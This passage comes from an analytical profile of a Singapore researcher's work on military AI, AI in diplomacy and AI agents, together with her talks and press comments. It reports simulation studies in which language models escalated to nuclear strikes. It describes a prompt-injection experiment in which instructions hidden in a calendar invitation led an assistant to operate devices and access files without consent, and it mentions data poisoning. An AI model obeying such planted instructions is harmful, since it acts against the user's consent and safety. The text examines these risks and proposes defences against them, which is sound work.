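Chew and Hemrajani wanted developers to build a bias towards de-escalation into any language models that states use in nuclear planning. They hoped international forums on military AI would adopt the idea.

Reducing escalation in a simulation can be quite easy. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the calm scenario from the 2024 study with a small model, Mistral 7B, and told it to write down ways to reduce risk before it acted. The average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear strikes stopped. They concluded that calls to restrict such models were premature, whereas Chew and Hemrajani wanted governments to hold off until researchers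 knew more. However, Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the extra caution kept the simulated countries from achieving their goals.

Payne's games suggest that the bias could be a serious disadvantage if an opponent knows about it. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its rivals learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four of its games against them despite having the stronger nuclear arsenal. The restraint also did not hold in games with a deadline, where GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight.

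This is limited evidence because there were only four games, and winning them mostly meant gaining territory, whereas a de-escalation bias is meant to avoid nuclear war. A real AI adviser would also leave the decision to a human leader, whose resolve might still deter an enemy. The danger is greatest where leaders are known to follow the machine's advice.

The bias would be safer if every nuclear state adopted it. A game between two copies of GPT-5.2 lasted the full 40 turns, while one between two copies of Claude ended in seven. But Lin argues that states could not verify such an agreement, because inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing its code. A government would have to make its own system more cautious without knowing whether its rivals had done the same.

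### Diplomacy

*The Role of AI in Modern Diplomacy* (2025), which Hemrajani wrote with Rick Tan, a lieutenant in Singapore's navy, was much more positive. They wanted diplomats to use AI to summarise and translate documents, detect early signs of conflict and draft peace proposals. In one system, users enter their preferences on territory, security, justice and the economy, and the software estimates how negotiable each point is for the main parties.

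Their best example comes from Libya, where the United Nations held online consultations with up to 1,000 people at a time. Participants used their phones to answer questions about security and elections, and the software showed where they agreed. Another example is a World Bank model that predicts how many refugees will arrive in Uganda, so that public services can prepare months ahead. For Singapore, they suggested using AI to model the results of different negotiating strategies in disputes over resources or borders. They did not report how accurate any of these tools had been, so the examples provide little evidence of what works.

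Hemrajani and Tan were warier of systems that recommend what to do in a crisis. They wrote that the Futures Lab, a research group at CSIS, had found that Meta's language model LLaMA "opted for the use of force in 45 per cent of simulations". That figure needs some correction because it was the top of a range for three models. The NPR story *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (Michigan Public, 2025) reported that Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemini favoured escalation "up to 45%" of the time. Hemrajani and Tan also left out that GPT-4o and Claude chose force in fewer than 17 per cent of scenarios.

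The research was probably *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, an earlier benchmark by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), who also led the nuclear benchmark. It asked models multiple-choice questions about 400 scenarios, whereas the simulations described above had them play through a crisis. The models included two sizes of Llama, and the smaller one chose force considerably more often. Its answers also varied by country. When the only choice was between force and no force, it recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but less often to China, India and Russia.

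These details strengthen the case for testing a system before diplomats rely on it. A foreign ministry would need to test the exact model it planned to use, with questions about its own country. Jensen and colleagues acknowledged that their 2025 scenarios over-represented rich and powerful states, so even a good score would be weak evidence of the quality of advice Singapore would get.

Hemrajani and Tan left the final judgement to diplomats because negotiation depends on trust and empathy. They cited the rapport between Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai in the 1970s, which helped the United States and China restore relations. They also warned that an enemy could tamper with a model so that it gave bad advice. Hemrajani is a mediator, and others in that field have reached a similar view. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, drew on a workshop with more than 45 mediators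 and technology experts and recommended AI tools that stay under the mediator's control. The participants also worried about confidentiality, which Hemrajani and Tan did not discuss. A negotiator who types a government's bottom line into an outside company's software may reveal too much.

### AI agents

Agentic AI systems plan and take actions in other software or devices with little human input. Hemrajani and Ian Monteiro wrote about them in *The Business Times*, a Singapore newspaper, on 21 October 2025. RSIS republished the article six days later as *Who's Accountable When AI Agents Go Rogue?* (2025).

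They began with an experiment in which security researchers hijacked an AI assistant through instructions hidden in a calendar invitation. The assistant made lights flicker, opened shutters and accessed files without the user's consent. This is an example of prompt injection, which is possible because a language model receives both its user's requests and the documents it reads as text, and can mistake an instruction in a document for a request from its user.

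Hemrajani and Monteiro argued that older security methods rely on software being predictable, while agents adapt and vary in how much they do on their own. They therefore wanted safeguards to match an agent's autonomy, so that a company would not treat a simple script like a system that decides for itself what to do. This is sensible, but they did not define levels of autonomy or say which safeguards each would need.

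They also wanted companies to control "non-human identities", the accounts and credentials that let programs, including AI agents, into other systems. Companies should limit what each identity can reach and record what it does. These controls would have helped only partly in the calendar case. The assistant already had permission to use the lights and files, so checking its identity would have revealed nothing wrong. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage, and requiring the user to approve certain actions could have stopped it.

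Hemrajani and Monteiro published another version in *BusinessWorld*, a Philippine newspaper. It leaves out the calendar experiment and mentions UNC3886, a state-linked hacking campaign reported in Singapore, as a sign of how attackers exploit systems that companies trust. The comparison is loose, since Hemrajani and Monteiro did not say the campaign involved AI agents. This version adds data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and calls for more cooperation within ASEAN.

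It twice praises the GovWare conference as a place for that cooperation. The RSIS version omits this praise. Monteiro is the founder and chief executive of Image Engine, which organises GovWare. Both versions disclose this at the end, but the connection is still a reason to discount the praise.

Both versions ask who should bear responsibility when an agent causes harm, but neither answers the question. The authors called for company boards, security chiefs and regulators to share accountability, but did not say how to divide it. They left out the companies that develop the models, although those companies have the most control over how an agent behaves.

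The regulator IMDA has since examined the question in a discussion paper with a group of lawyers and other experts. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the paper lists seven kinds of people and companies that may be involved, from model developers to outsiders who are harmed. It suggests that developers should deal with general risks, while businesses that use an agent should add safeguards for their particular use. This is closer to an answer than "shared accountability", though the paper also does not propose new rules.

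Most of the group thought existing law could handle many cases, but the paper describes serious obstacles. Contracts usually do not protect outsiders, and companies can use them to shift risk onto consumers. A person who sues for negligence must show which of several companies caused the harm, and may never get the full facts. Hemrajani and Monteiro's proposal to keep records of what each agent does would help, because a court could at least see which account took which action.

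Records would not settle every case. An attacker was to blame in the calendar experiment, but an agent can also do damage when nobody has tampered with it and everyone involved has taken reasonable care. The IMDA paper leaves this problem for further study, and for now the victim bears the loss.

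## Talks and press comments

RSIS lists 24 talks by Hemrajani between June 2022 and March 2025: three in 2022, five in 2023, thirteen in 2024 and three in 2025. Each entry gives her role, the event and usually a title, but no summary of what she said. The list is good evidence of who invited her and on what subjects, but not of whether anyone changed a policy after hearing her.

The list of talks on Hemrajani's RSIS profile is out of date. It includes none after March 2025, although she spoke at the GovWare conference that October and RSIS added an article from the same month to the profile.

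### Audiences and roles

| Main audience | Talks | Examples of subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and cybersecurity professionals | 6 | AI, zero trust, cybersecurity training |
| Telecoms and cable companies | 5 | Network security, cloud security, cables |
| Embassies, police and armed forces | 5 | Singapore's cyber laws, maritime cybersecurity |
| Diplomats and policy researchers | 4 | ASEAN security, competition over technology |
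| Academic and technical researchers | 2 | Cables, online safety |
| Students | 2 | Deepfakes, technological cooperation with China |

The groups are approximate because many of these events attract a mix of officials, companies and researchers. The most common subject was cybersecurity, with about nine talks. Four talks were about international politics and three about cables or other underwater infrastructure. Four titles mention AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

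Hemrajani gave three keynotes, all in 2024, on undersea cables, the effects of US-China technology competition on Southeast Asia, and technological cooperation with China. She also moderated two panels, sat on seven others and gave a guest lecture. At Reuters' Momentum AI event in December 2024, she answered questions on stage about cybersecurity. RSIS calls her a "speaker" at the other ten events, which could mean anything from a full presentation to a few minutes in a longer session.

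The number of talks listed for her rose from five in 2023 to thirteen in 2024. Her submarine cable report of May 2024 explains little of the increase. Nine of the thirteen talks came after the report, but only two of those were about cables, and the other seven ranged from deepfakes to telecoms policy. She may have become better known, or RSIS may have kept a fuller list that year.

### Companies and technical specialists

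Hemrajani spoke at GSMA events in three consecutive years. She discussed trust in mobile networks in August 2022, cloud security in July 2023, and policies for growth and innovation in July 2024. The GSMA is the trade association for mobile operators, the audience closest to her old career. In November 2024 she joined a panel at Telecoms World Asia in Bangkok on whether it was time to reshape network security.

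That September she spoke about cables at two events. She gave the keynote at a workshop on digital technology in shipping, organised by the National University of Singapore's Centre for Maritime Studies, and joined a panel at Submarine Networks World, a cable industry conference. The panel's title, "The Silent Assassin – Protecting Cables from Growing Cybersecurity Threats", is more alarming than her cable report of that May, which attributed most damage to accidents. Conference organisers often choose such titles, so it is weak evidence that she had changed her mind.

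She also spoke to audiences closer to everyday security work. Her first listed talk, for the trade publication CyberSecAsia, was about introducing zero trust security one step at a time. In July 2024 she spoke about cybersecurity training at a conference of ISACA, a professional body for people who audit and secure computer systems.

### Governments, armed forces and diplomats

In December 2022 Hemrajani spoke about Singapore's cybersecurity laws to the Hong Kong police unit that coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure. In May 2024 she described Singapore's cybersecurity strategy to a group from the Royal Thai Armed Forces' Strategic Studies Centre. The group was visiting RSIS, so this talk may reflect the school's standing more than her own.

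In March 2023, Hemrajani moderated a panel on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure for the French embassy in Singapore and the French navy. She returned to the embassy in March 2025 for a seminar on new technologies in naval warfare. None of her 18 listed publications is mainly about naval warfare, although the cable report covers sabotage at sea. That same month, she took part in a Dutch embassy roundtable on maritime cybersecurity and underwater infrastructure.

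Two of her more diplomatic engagements included closed-door sessions. In December 2023 she was a regional expert at an ASEAN-France workshop in Bali on how ASEAN could keep control of its own security agenda. The following month she gave a keynote on US-China technology competition at ISEAS, a Singapore research institute, and then joined a private discussion. Officials can speak more freely in such sessions, so an outside expert may have more effect there than on a public panel, though people who weren't present can't verify this.

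RSIS also lists her as a member of a proposed study group on the safety and security of digital infrastructure, dated December 2023. The group would be part of the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), a network of research institutes that discusses regional security and offers ideas to governments. It would bring her closer to policy work than most conferences do, but RSIS does not say whether it went ahead.

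### Students and researchers

In April 2024 Hemrajani gave the keynote on technological cooperation with China at a forum organised by Business China and River Valley High School's Bicultural Leaders' Academy. In October she lectured on deepfakes and misinformation to an undergraduate communications class at Singapore Management University. She published a journal article on deepfakes the same year, so this lecture, unlike the naval seminar, was clearly on a subject she had researched.

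According to RSIS, *Marine Policy* and Oxford Intersections have also invited Hemrajani to review scholarly work on undersea cables and on AI in terrorism. RSIS does not mention how many reviews she completed.

### Talks about AI

Her first listed talk on AI, at GovWare in October 2023, was about whether AI was a friend or foe to cybersecurity, or "a bit of both". At the AI Summit in Singapore in May 2024, she moderated a panel on companies' experiences of making AI secure.

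The panel on AGI took place on 9 October 2024. Big Data World's *2024 Conference Programme* (2024) listed the panel's topics as progress towards AGI, its ethical and social effects, and strategies for developing and using it. The programme described AGI as a possible way to speed up science and solve some of humanity's most pressing problems, but this was the organisers' description, and Hemrajani may have been more sceptical. None of her listed publications is mainly about AGI, so they reveal little about how soon she expected it or which risks worried her most.

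The event's speaker page helps date the change in her stated research interests. By that October, her biography included digital infrastructure, emerging technologies and AI, as the newer RSIS description does. It did not yet mention disinformation or terrorism, though she had published on both that August.

The most prominent political event on the list was the ASEAN Future Forum in Hanoi in February 2025. RSIS describes it as a "Track 1.5" conference, in which officials and outside experts take part together, and says heads of government attended. More than 600 people came in person, according to VietnamPlus' *Future forum 2025 affirms ASEAN’s position in world of turmoil* (2025).

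Hemrajani's session was called "AI, Quantum, and Beyond: Balancing Innovation and Regulation for Comprehensive Security". Vietnam Law Magazine's *2025 ASEAN Future Forum wraps up in Hanoi* (2025) lists a plenary on emerging technologies and "comprehensive security" on the second afternoon, which was probably this session. VietnamPlus reported broad agreement there that ASEAN needed effective ways to govern technologies such as AI, but it did not name or quote Hemrajani, so the report does not establish her own position.

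The news agency quoted Matthias Kettemann, a professor at the University of Innsbruck, who thought ASEAN could take a lead in governing AI. He wanted more transparency, without holding back innovation, and clear legal tools to define who is responsible when people use AI. Hemrajani and Ian Monteiro raised the same problem of responsibility that October in their article on AI agents, and they did not solve it either.

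The forum's proposals were meant to inform ASEAN's plans for the period up to 2045, so the forum could have influenced policy. Tracing any influence to Hemrajani would require knowing what she proposed and finding it in a later ASEAN document. Her place on the programme shows only that she had a chance to present her ideas to people close to government.

### Later conference appearances

On 21 October 2025 Hemrajani spoke at GovWare in a session on the "weaponisation" and protection of critical underwater infrastructure. Her article with Monteiro, whose company organises the conference, came out the same day. That connection makes the invitation slightly weaker evidence of independent demand for her views, but the conference had already invited her in 2023, and she had worked on the session's subject for years.

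ORCA also listed her as a speaker at its 2025 Global Conference on New Sinology, a meeting about the study of China, but gave no title for her talk. The invitation fits her interest in China's technology companies and laws.

The events company IQPC listed her on an undated page as a member of the opening panel at a subsea industry conference. The panel was to cover AI tools for assessing financial risk, the use of data to predict good investments, and the market for subsea energy, security and networks. These topics were more commercial than her cable research, which deals mainly with law, sabotage and repair, and closer to her earlier consulting work on the financial value of projects.

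### Comments in the press

*The Straits Times* quoted Hemrajani in October 2022. RSIS gives the article's headline, "Looking Past Joko, America's India Embrace", but not her words. The newspaper may have quoted her on India's app ban, since her commentary on it had come out the same week.

The broadcaster CNA republished Hemrajani's July 2025 article with Liu WeiYi on the scam centre crisis in Myanmar.

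Her fullest press comment, on AI in diplomacy, appears in *AI reshaping diplomacy* (Vaswani, 2026), a Bloomberg opinion column from June. The column describes a "second brain" that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built with the open-source software NanoClaw. It turns speeches, transcripts and other material, much of it the minister's own, into a searchable database. The Star in Malaysia reprinted the column in July as *Can AI broker peace?*, including her comment.

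Hemrajani warned Vaswani that an AI system's results depend on the data people put into it ("Garbage in, garbage out"), and that hackers or others could manipulate these systems and cause "strategic miscalculations". She wanted to "keep humans in the loop" because mistakes in diplomacy can have such serious consequences.

The two dangers need different precautions. Bad data can mislead a ministry even without an attack. For example, a tool like Balakrishnan's could present an old speech as current policy, so staff would need to keep the collection up to date and check the source of each answer. An attacker might plant a false document or hide instructions in one. To guard against that, the ministry would also need to control who could add material and what the software could do with it.

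The column uses several of the same examples as Hemrajani's 2025 commentary with Rick Tan, including the Libyan consultations, the World Bank's refugee forecasts, and Kissinger and Zhou. Vaswani credits her only with the warnings. Vaswani may also have drawn on the commentary or the interview for the rest of the column, but both writers could have found these examples elsewhere.

Her last piece of advice is weaker than her earlier writing. In the published quotation, she uses "humans in the loop" without defining it, although she and Alvin Chew had criticised that idea as too vague a year earlier. She may have said more in the interview, since columnists usually print only a few sentences. Balakrishnan's rule, "You can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability", at least makes clear that a person must answer for the result.

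Vaswani also raised a problem that affects Hemrajani's advice. Junior diplomats and policy staff have traditionally drafted briefs, combined country reports and prepared speeches, all of which a tool like the minister's could do. Vaswani argued that junior diplomats still need time with languages, other cultures and senior colleagues to develop judgement. If software takes over too much of their early work, a ministry that keeps a person in every decision could still, some years later, have few people experienced enough to notice the software's mistakes.
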